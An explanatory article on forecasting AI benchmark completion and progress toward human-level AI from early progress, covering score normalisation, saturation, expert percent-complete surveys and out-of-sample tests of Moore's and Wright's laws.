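# Forecasting when AI benchmarks and safety research agendas will be completed from early progress

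## What does it mean to forecast completion from early progress?

Forecasting completion from early progress means predicting when a task will end by estimating what share of it is finished, noting how long that share took, and assuming the rest will go at the same pace. For example, someone who has read a quarter of a book in two hours would expect to need six more. In artificial intelligence (AI), the method suits benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare their models, because scores and dates are on record. It is much less suited to research agendas in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because hardly anyone knows how much work such an agenda contains.

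### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, for example, describes a set of very hard mathematics problems on which a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none. Software benchmarks need a less direct rule, because a bug can be fixed in many ways. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how SWE-bench Verified scores models on 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the original code, and writes a change. Evaluators then run hidden tests, some of which failed on the old code and should now pass, while the rest check that nothing else has broken. The model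 earns the point only if every test passes.

A percentage of this kind is not yet a fraction complete, which is the share of the distance from a starting level to a stated finish line that models have covered. Guessing lifts the bottom of the scale. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, removes this floor with the formula

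(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which averages 0 for pure guessing and equals 1 for a perfect paper. The correction can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose the best score on a four-option test goes from 25% to 30% in six months. Anyone who reads that as "30% done" will expect the whole job to take 20 months. The corrected figure is 5/75, or one fifteenth, and at that pace the whole job takes 90 months.

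The ceiling, the highest value a measure can reach, is often below 100% because some tasks have wrong answer keys, missing information or tests that reject good work. If the ceiling is known, it can replace the 1 in the denominator, which gives (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The highest score a model can achieve on a benchmark usually isn't known until late. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If no model could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before, so the benchmark would be almost finished, even though it would look four-fifths done and slowing down to someone who assumed a ceiling of 100%. FrontierMath also had more faulty problems than expected.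 When the research group Epoch AI published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be conservative. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

Models can pass some faulty tasks, so the share of faulty tasks in a benchmark doesn't determine the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and took this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. The best models had already scored 80.3% on it, more than the 70% they could reach if every broken task were impossible to pass. This is probably partly because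 some of the broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete fixes.

We also can't assume that the questions models still fail are faulty. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images. All 12 got the same 695 questions wrong, and manual checks confirmed defects in 27.8% of those, but the rest may just be hard.

### Completion and saturation

Completion means reaching a threshold that the forecaster set in advance, such as 90% of the attainable score or a specified level of human performance. For example, OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, and people succeed on 72.4% of its tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 75.0%, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. A forecaster who had chosen the human score as the threshold would call the benchmark complete at that point, although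 GPT-5.4 still failed a quarter of the tasks and a better model could easily score higher.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is saturated. The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The top three scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, which puts first and third place about one and a half questions apart.

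*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by comparing the spread among the top five models with the noise expected from a test of that size. It also requires that scores be near the highest level yet observed. When the top models cluster at a low score, the paper uses the term stagnation instead, because a new kind of model may widen the gaps between scores again. A benchmark can saturate before models reach a demanding completion threshold. It can also still separate models well after they pass a modest one, as OSWorld-Verified did. The time benchmarks have taken to saturate is therefore a separate measure from the time they took to complete.

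### The linear rule

If models have covered a fraction *f* of the distance after time *t*, the simplest forecast is

total time = *t* / *f*,

which leaves *t*/*f* − *t* still to go. This is the linear rule. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied it to experts' estimates of how far their fields had come towards human-level AI (the "HLAI" of the title), dividing the years elapsed by the fraction done. The rule is touchy when *f* is small. The economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his own field had come 5–10% of the way in twenty years; 10% implies 200 years in total and 5% implies 400.

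The rule assumes a known finish line that doesn't move. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, asks for somewhat more. A dated forecast needs a defined target, a quantity against which to track progress, such as calendar time or computing power, and a criterion for deciding when a model has crossed the threshold. Without that criterion, two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

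The rule also assumes a measure on which progress is steady, but progress sometimes comes in bursts. On 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records that these solved many of the 68 problems at once. A forecaster could have learned very little about October from the number of problems solved in September.

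Finally, inputs have to continue on their earlier trend. If money, researchers or computing power grow quickly at first and then level off, the early pace will overstate the later one. Outsiders often cannot check these inputs. Costa assembled public records on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model, for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. A change in the testing set-up can also distort the trend, since a larger budget for each question may raise a score even if the model is the same.

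### How the choice of scale decides the answer

Suppose a benchmark has no guessing floor and no faulty tasks, and counts as complete when the best score reaches 90%. In six months, the best score rises from 10% to 20%. On raw scores, models have covered 10 of the 80 points between start and completion, so *f* is one eighth. The total is therefore 48 months, of which 42 remain.

We can also measure the same progress in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of getting a task right. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, 20% has −1.39, 50% has 0 and 90% has +2.20. The move from 10% to 20% covers 0.81 of the 4.39 units between the start (10%) and the finish (90%), so *f* is about 0.185. The forecast total is then 32.5 months, of which about 26 remain.

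The odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A straight line on log-odds means the odds grow by the same factor every six months.

| Months after the 20% score | Straight line on raw scores | Straight line on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 36% |
| 12 | 40% | 56% |
| 18 | 50% | 74% |
| 24 | 60% | 86% |
| 30 | 70% | 94% |
| 42 | 90% | 99% |

Other scales give different dates. If someone sees that the score has doubled and expects it to keep doubling every six months, they will forecast 90% in 13 months and an impossible score above 100% about a month later. The scale also affects how much a higher finish line delays completion. Moving the finish line from 90% to 99% adds about five months on raw scores but almost 18 on log-odds, where progress slows over the last few percentage points.

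There is a reason to prefer log-odds for benchmarks, though it is weaker than it looks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply the score responds to the gap between them, and σ the logistic function, which bends a straight line into an S shape between 0 and 1. Log-odds undo σ exactly. The log-odds of the score equal α(*C* − *D*), so if capability grows by the same amount each year, the log-odds climb in a straight line. Ho and colleagues did find roughly straight growth among leading models, at about 0.55 of their units a year, without building time into the formula. But the logistic function is what defines those units in the first place, and a different S-shaped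 function would space the models somewhat differently. The formula also runs from 0% to 100%. On a real benchmark with a floor and a ceiling, the forecaster has to correct the score before taking log-odds.

Costa shows that the choice of scale can change how fast models appear to improve. He compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. The slope is 0.976 on log-odds, so a gain on MMLU goes with a gain of about the same size on MMLU-Pro. It rises to 1.312 on raw percentages, which makes the same models seem to improve nearly a third faster on MMLU-Pro. With so few models, the log-odds slope could plausibly be anywhere from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa does not treat log-odds as the one correct scale.

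### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Both straight lines in the example pass exactly through the two known scores, so their in-sample fit (how closely a curve matches the data used to produce it) is perfect, yet their forecasts are more than 15 months apart. With more data points the fit would no longer be perfect, but a close fit still wouldn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because a flexible enough curve can follow almost any history. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* holds that only new data, not used in the fitting, can show how accurate a forecast is.

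A check of that kind is an out-of-sample test, and in the example it would take six months. A next score close to 30% would favour the line on raw scores, and one close to 36% would favour the line on log-odds. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), a study of how scores grow as models use more computation, made a similar comparison with real data. It fitted a straight line and a logistic curve to early results, both against the logarithm of time, and then compared them with 90 later averages. The logistic curve was modestly more accurate, with a typical error of 2.50 percentage points against 2.83 for the straight line, and it did better in eight of ten categories.

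A forecaster who does not want to wait can make a hindcast, which is a forecast made using only the data available at a past date and then compared with what followed. Hindcasts take little effort and can cover many benchmarks at once, but they are easy to spoil. Someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally choose the benchmark or curve that works. Revised data can also bring later information into the forecast. A hindcast of FrontierMath from January 2026 should use the scores as they stood that month, errors included, rather than those from the version Epoch AI corrected in June.

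Either test needs a baseline forecast for comparison. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, bases the whole procedure on testing against reasonable alternatives. An average error of eight months is good if guessing the typical lifetime of earlier benchmarks would have been off by two years, but poor if that guess would have been off by five months.

### Why a research agenda is harder

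A research agenda is a stated set of problems that a group intends to solve, whether or not there is a test for solving them. Epoch AI could make a benchmark out of open mathematical problems because it fixed the list at 68 and stated each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Most agendas have neither a fixed list nor a checker, so the denominator of the fraction completed can change.

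If a group solves five of the 20 problems on a hypothetical agenda in two years, the linear rule gives eight years in total. If the work on those five reveals 20 new problems, the fraction done falls from a quarter to an eighth and the total doubles to 16 years, even though the group has still solved five. If instead ten of the open problems turn out not to matter, the fraction rises to a half and the total drops to four years without the group solving any more. And if the group replaces its list with a different one, the old fraction doesn't measure progress on the new list.

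AI Impacts raises a version of this difficulty for human-level AI, where some of the subfields that matter may not exist yet. A survey of existing subfields can't count the work left in those that don't exist. Benchmarks also change, as FrontierMath did, but in numbered versions, so anyone with access to the tasks can run an old model on the new version to make the scores comparable. A safety team that rewrites its list of problems has no comparable way to re-score its progress in earlier years.

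## What happened when experts' estimates of percent complete were extrapolated?

At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, Hanson was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated about 27% of its sentences true. The conference led Hanson, who had been an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, to the guess of 5–10% in twenty years described above. A few other veterans there gave roughly the same figure, and none had noticed progress speeding up.

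Hanson kept asking until 2017 and collected answers from about 15 experts, often after a talk or at a private meeting. He asked how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities. He asked them to judge the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to do well.

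The table lists answers from named experts. The notes on pace draw on AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column applies the linear rule, which gives 380 more years for an answer of 5% in 2012.

| Expert and year | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Implied year of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 2392 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 2192 |
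| Wendy Hall, 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | After 3993 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 2093 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | – |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | After 3994 |
| Timothy Meese, 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 2394 |
| Francesca Rossi, 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 2195 |
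| Margaret Boden, 2015 | None in particular | 5% | – | 2395 |
| David Kelley, 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 2395 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 2196 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | – |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 2396 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – | After 5997 |

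Experts' answers on the same subject could imply dates a century apart. Cardie's answer on language implies 2093 and Kautz's implies 2196, even though Kautz answered three years later and had seen progress accelerate. Nobody had defined human-level language ability, so each expert used their own definition.

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. When AI Impacts extrapolated the answers, the median was 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. A 5% answer given in 2012 produces exactly that date. With so few answers, most of them round numbers, the median could easily have been different. A 10% answer from the same year would have made the median 172 years.

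### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a much larger set of answers, from a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 responded. Some of them received a version of Hanson's question, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives its wording. These respondents named the area they had worked in longest and the number of years they had spent in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a percentage of the distance from that starting point to software with roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there.

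AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out four from people who thought their area had already reached human level. The results varied greatly with respondents' experience.

| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016, 20 or more years in the area | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
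| 2016, under 10 years | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016, everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |

The overall figure of 36 years is close to the median when researchers directly estimated the time until an even chance of human-level AI (40 years from 2016). This is weak support, because the direct estimates depended heavily on how the question was asked. AI Impacts reports that respondents who were asked for the chance of human-level AI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Others, who first considered a series of specific occupations, gave a median of 90 years for an even chance of automating all labour.

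### Why experience changes the forecast

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. The median career was six years. If progress is accelerating, a longer career includes more of the slow early years, which lowers the average pace and makes the forecast date later.

Suppose ability in some area doubles every five years. It was at 1 unit twenty years ago and is at 16 now, and human level is 100. A researcher who started twenty years ago has seen 15 of 99 units covered, and linear extrapolation gives another 112 years. A colleague who started five years ago, when the level was 8, has seen 8 of 92 units covered, which gives about 52 more years. If the doubling continues, the area will reach human level in about 13 years, so both forecasts are too late, the first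 by much more. But if progress slows to its twenty-year average, the 112-year forecast will be right.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson argues for trusting people who have spent twenty years on hard problems, because they know which obstacles they have failed to overcome. He argues that people who think about AI in general reason abstractly and neglect the messy details. The survey by Grace and colleagues gives some evidence for this. Its even-odds date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 45 years away, but its date for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply was 122 years away, even though the two events are nearly the same. Hanson adds that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay similar.

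Experience does not seem to make researchers more pessimistic in general. Years since starting a PhD did not predict the direct forecasts that Grace and colleagues collected. The veterans' later dates are therefore probably due more to the longer period they averaged over than to pessimism. However, years since starting a PhD are not the same as years in one area, and only eight people had 20 or more years in one area.

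Tenure also doesn't explain the whole gap, since the median was 142 years for the eight veterans of 2016 and 372 for Hanson's experts. The choice of subfields may explain some of the rest. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who published at machine-learning conferences, where stalled areas would have had few authors, while Hanson included older areas such as knowledge representation.

Both medians also depend on the assumption that AI will reach human level when the median subfield does. *AGI Timelines* (2016), a critique of Hanson's forecast, accepts this if the subfields are different tasks that an AI must master, such as vision and language. But some subfields are competing guesses about how to build intelligence. If one approach succeeds, it can make the others obsolete, and slow progress in the median subfield no longer matters. The essay gives the example of genetic algorithms, which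 had come to look fairly obsolete compared with neural networks.

### The savings account and the computing bill

Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, objected that the linear rule fails when progress depends on something that grows exponentially. For example, one dollar growing at 10% a year takes about 241 years to become $10 billion. It reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years. Applying the linear rule at that point gives a total of 2,174 years, about nine times the correct figure, when only 24 years remain. On a logarithmic scale, the account is a tenth of the way when it holds $10, after about 24 years, so the rule gives a total of about 240 years, which is roughly right.

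The same problem could affect experts' percentages, because the resources behind AI research were growing exponentially. Computing power available for AI had risen about a thousandfold in the twenty years that Hanson's first respondents were judging. Extrapolating their estimates assumes that this growth continues. Xu calculated what another 372 years of it would mean. World output growing at 3.5% a year would multiply spending by about 10⁵. If the price of computing fell tenfold every 7.7 years, as it had in the past, each dollar would buy 10⁴⁸ times more computing. Together these would allow about 10⁵³ times more computing for a single training run. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so a run at the end of Hanson's timeline would use about 10⁷⁶.

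It is hard to believe that human-level AI needs so much computation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses thermodynamic limits to estimate that evolution performed at most 10⁴⁵ useful operations in its search for the human brain. The run on Hanson's timeline would use 10³¹ times as many. Xu and Shulman concluded that experts' percentages must rise faster as resources grow, with much of the apparent progress coming near the end. They pointed to chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history and more than 90% of the growth in brain size. But few people would call an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities 90% of the way to human level.

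This argument is much stronger against the 372-year forecast than against the shorter ones. The 142-year forecast implies about 10⁴³ operations, which is very high but below Erdil's limit, and the 36-year forecast implies only about 10²⁸. Xu objected to forecasts of a few decades because computing for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, mostly through higher spending, and nobody could keep that up for thirty years.

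Someone defending Hanson could argue that the bottleneck is knowing how to build human-level AI, not computing, and that the 10⁷⁶ operations are just what will be available when researchers work it out. This defense works only if the pace of new ideas doesn't depend on hardware, and Hanson himself doubts that.

### Does growth in inputs rescue the forecast?

In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson ties AI progress to innovation across the whole economy rather than to calendar time, and counts each doubling of output as one step. If output doubles every fifteen years, three centuries contain twenty steps. If it came to double every month, ten of those steps would take ten months. He also thinks hardware drives part of AI progress. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms?* suggests this is because researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need better hardware to try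 them.

Machine-learning researchers' answers in a 2016 survey were roughly what they would be if progress followed the logarithm of hardware price. AI Impacts told them that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper in a decade and asked how much less progress they would have expected if it had become only 5 times cheaper. The median answer was 50% less, while an exactly logarithmic relationship would give 46% less.

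The savings example isn't a problem if experts already judge progress on a logarithmic scale. In that case, 5% means 5% of the equal steps, and the linear rule works as long as the steps keep coming at the same rate. The amount of computing required is still a problem, because if each thousandfold increase adds 5%, going from zero to 100% takes twenty such increases, or a factor of 10⁶⁰.

Hanson can avoid that number if progress follows economic growth and depends less on computing. The economy doubles one and a third times in twenty years, so at 5% per twenty years, reaching 100% would take about 27 doublings and leave the economy roughly 100 million times larger. That is still a lot of growth, but it doesn't require more computing than evolution could have used. However, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's gains in training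 efficiency came from innovations that help more as computing grows. This supports Hanson's guess that better hardware makes better algorithms possible, and makes it harder for him to treat computing as a minor input.

His measure also gives a much earlier date if computing grows faster than the economy. At the tenfold annual growth Xu cited, a thousandfold increase takes three years instead of twenty, so the remaining 95% would take 57 years instead of the 380 in the original calculation. Growth that fast could not last 57 years either, so this figure is not a forecast, but it shows that a calendar date means little without a forecast of the inputs.

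None of these calculations includes improvements in software. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more, though the estimates are very uncertain. Such a trend can't continue for centuries, because even a threefold annual fall would, after 372 years, make each unit of computing about 10¹⁷⁷ times as effective.

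Erdil criticises Hanson's method by name and prefers to start from the resources a task should require. He assumes that the computing needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's is between what developers have already used and the 10⁴⁵ limit, with each tenfold step equally likely. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked. His approach accounts for exponential growth, but its estimate depends heavily on an upper limit that could be many orders of magnitude too high.

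### How the subfields have fared

We can test Hanson's extrapolation before 2392, because the linear rule also predicts how far each subfield should have progressed by now. Cardie's answer implies that language had covered 33% of the distance by 2026, and Kautz's implies 15%. Mitchell's puts analogical reasoning at 8.5%, and Dollar's puts robotic grasping below 1.6%.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the oldest answers about ten years after Hanson began collecting them. He concluded that many of the method's predictions were terrible. He had objected to the estimates several years earlier, so he wasn't a neutral judge, and he relied largely on his impressions.

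Christiano's clearest case was language, where he thought the field had covered far more than another 20% of the distance between 2013 and 2023, and found it increasingly difficult to name a task on which models were still worse than people. Later evidence is stronger. In 2014, Peter Norvig, who had agreed with Cardie's 20%, told Hanson that the field still had far to go on deeper question answering. In 2025, Erdil listed question answering and reading comprehension among the capabilities that mattered most, along with programming and mathematics, and pointed out that none of them appeared in a 2016 table of what AI could do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI's proofs settled many of the Erdős problems described earlier. A field a third of the way to human level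 could not have produced these results, so the extrapolations for language failed.

For analogy, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten puzzles of the kind Mitchell had used in her research, in which a solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another in the same way. The model got nine right. It missed the one in which "a" became "ab" and it had to change "z", answering "zb" where Christiano presumed the intended answer was "zy". Mitchell's estimate that the field was less than a tenth of the way along therefore looks far too low for these puzzles, which researchers in 1992 would have recognised as their problem. But ten puzzles are a small test, and the model might have seen similar ones in training. Models' later successes in mathematics and programming don't show whether the estimate was too low for analogical reasoning as a whole, because those tasks don't test analogy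 separately from everything else a model has learned.

Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Christiano thought robots might be roughly at human level in simulation and doubted that the field had covered less than 10% of the distance in the past decade, but he had no measurement. In March 2025 Erdil wrote that robotics still lacked good benchmarks and that systems would do very poorly on them if they existed. That doesn't show Dollar's figure of under 1% was right. Erdil argued that a score near zero is little help in predicting when AI will master a task, because benchmark scores do not rise in a straight line. Dollar had also reported noticeable acceleration, which the linear rule does not account for.

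Several other answers can't be scored because nobody stated what would count as success. Christiano skipped knowledge representation because he didn't know what Shanahan's 10% referred to, and he knew of no way to measure progress in computer-assisted training. He believed AI was close to or past human level at early vision, but Meese studied vision in humans and may have meant how well scientists understand it. If so, the answer doesn't belong in a forecast of AI. The researchers who answered the 2016 survey also predicted specific feats, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* graded forecasts of that kind.

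We don't yet know when AI will reach human level, and here too the verdict depends on the measure. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after GPT-3 appeared, Hanson gives a median date of 2150 and considers human-level AI very unlikely within thirty years. He discounts impressive demonstrations, which he says have come along every decade since 1950, and looks instead at how much the world pays for AI's work compared with human work. On that measure, progress had been very slow. Epoch AI likewise finds that the economic effects of AI have stayed muted even as models match experts on benchmarks, partly because benchmark tasks are cleaner and better defined than real jobs. Experts looking at the same models could therefore report very different percentages complete, depending on whether they counted solved tasks or wages.

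## How accurate are Moore's law and Wright's law out of sample?

Researchers can test extrapolation much better on prices than on experts' percentages because they have annual costs for dozens of products, enough for thousands of hindcasts.

Most of these tests use one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, is the claim that a technology's cost or performance changes by a constant percentage each year. It is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Wright's law is the claim that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying aeroplane manufacturing.

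### When the two laws give the same forecast

For a falling cost, Moore's law is

*p* = *p*₀ e^(−μ*t*),

where *p* is the unit cost after *t* years, *p*₀ the cost at the start, and μ the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. When μ is small it is close to the percentage fall, so μ = 0.10 means that costs drop by about 10% a year. Wright's law is

*p* = *B* *x*^(−*w*),

where *x* is cumulative production, *B* a constant, and *w* a number for how strongly cost responds to production. Doubling production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), so a *w* of 0.32 means that each doubling makes the product about 20% cheaper.

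Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *r*, so that *x* = *x*₀e^(*rt*). Putting this into Wright's law gives

*p* = *B* *x*₀^(−*w*) e^(−*wrt*),

which is Moore's law with μ = *wr*. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and solar panels are a good example. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate from 41 years of data that *w* is 0.380 and *r* is 0.318. These multiply to 0.1209, and the average yearly fall in the logarithm of the price was 0.1213.

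Moore's law and Wright's law can match even when annual production is quite erratic, because a bad year cuts that year's output but hardly changes the total ever made. According to a formula from Lafond and colleagues, if production grows about 10% a year, growth in cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as growth in annual production.

### Hindcasts of rival formulas

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of annual data. The formulas were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula by Goddard in which cost depends on annual production, and two that combined these ideas. They made hindcasts from successive past years and measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast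 and actual costs.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as good. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons, and Moore's law did slightly worse over long ones. A formula by Nordhaus that used both time and cumulative production fitted the past well, but its out-of-sample errors were so large and inconsistent that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, and beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

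Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on 51 products, fitting each forecast to only five yearly changes in cost. They assumed that the forecaster already knew future production, which gave Wright's law an advantage, but it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Someone forecasting the future would also have to predict production, and would probably lose this small advantage. In an earlier comparison of solar cost projections with actual costs, for example, engineers' projections and those based on Wright's law were both inaccurate, partly because forecasters had wrongly assumed that production would keep growing at recent rates, sometimes as high as 50% a year.

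The working paper *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) is much more favourable to Wright's law. Alberth studied 12 technologies, including solar panels, memory chips, Brazilian ethanol and the Ford Model T. He refitted the law each time a new data point arrived and forecast costs after one to six further doublings of production. The average error was close to zero on a logarithmic scale. Lafond and colleagues report that Alberth also found Wright's law vastly superior to a time trend, but neither they nor Nagy and colleagues could confirm this.

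The larger tests deserve more weight on this point than Alberth's. Alberth had up to 130 forecasts for one doubling, but only four of the 12 technologies had enough data for six doublings, and all 12 had been at least somewhat successful. However, the larger tests are not independent of each other, because they mostly use the same database of costs, collected at the Santa Fe Institute.

Alberth also found that forecasts that correctly predict the average logarithm of cost underestimate the average cost. Suppose two products are each forecast to cost $100, but one ends up costing $200 and the other $50. The logarithmic errors cancel out, but the average cost is $125. Someone who used such forecasts to budget for many technologies would therefore set aside too little money.

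A forecaster using Wright's law must also decide whether to count the production of one factory, one country or the whole world, and whether to include related designs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen. Several reasonable versions of the law gave materially different forecasts even when they assumed the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production.

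The laws do have different implications for policy. If making more units lowers costs, a government can make a technology cheap sooner by buying more of it now. Under Moore's law, buying more would not make costs fall any sooner. We can't tell which is right from records in which production and time rise together, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that higher production causes lower costs. Lower prices may also raise production, because people buy more.

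### How the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large an error to expect from a Moore's law forecast. They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the logarithm of performance, or minus the logarithm of cost, so that *y* rises with progress. Each year, *y* changes by μ + *n*, where μ is a fixed drift and *n* is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Later years do not undo the shock.

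A forecaster has to estimate μ by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel out, so the estimate is the total progress over those *m* years divided by *m*. This is the linear rule applied to a logarithmic scale, as in the savings example. The hindcasts of Moore's law therefore test the linear rule under good conditions, with a clear measure and a long record.

After another τ years, the true value is

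*y* + μτ + (the sum of τ new shocks),

while the forecast is *y* + μ̂τ, where μ̂ is the estimated drift. Subtracting gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ new shocks).

The new shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τ*K*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* past changes and has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying an error in the drift by τ years multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²*K*²/*m*. Past and future shocks are also independent of each other, so the expected squared error is

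*K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks and would be there even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/*m* term comes from error in estimating the drift. The table shows the result for five observed changes. Its last column gives the factor by which a typical forecast would miss, using Farmer and Lafond's estimate of *K* = 0.15 for solar panels.

| Horizon | From future shocks | From estimated drift | Expected squared error | Typical error | Typical factor |
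|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5*K*² | 5*K*² | 10*K*² | 3.2*K* | 1.6 |
| 10 years | 10*K*² | 20*K*² | 30*K*² | 5.5*K* | 2.3 |

The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, error in the estimated drift is the larger source, and a longer record helps a lot. With 33 yearly changes instead of five, the expected squared error at ten years falls from 30*K*² to 13*K*².

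Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but in the data, fast years tended to follow other fast years. A forecaster therefore learns less about the long-run pace from five changes in the same fast period than from five independent ones.

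A version of the model with correlated shocks matched the errors well. For a known *K* and five observed changes, it raises the expected squared error from 10*K*² to about 16*K*² at five years and from 30*K*² to about 51*K*² at ten. But Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to fit these same errors, so the improved match is not an out-of-sample result. The average of the correlations they estimated for individual technologies was weaker and did not fit the errors as well.

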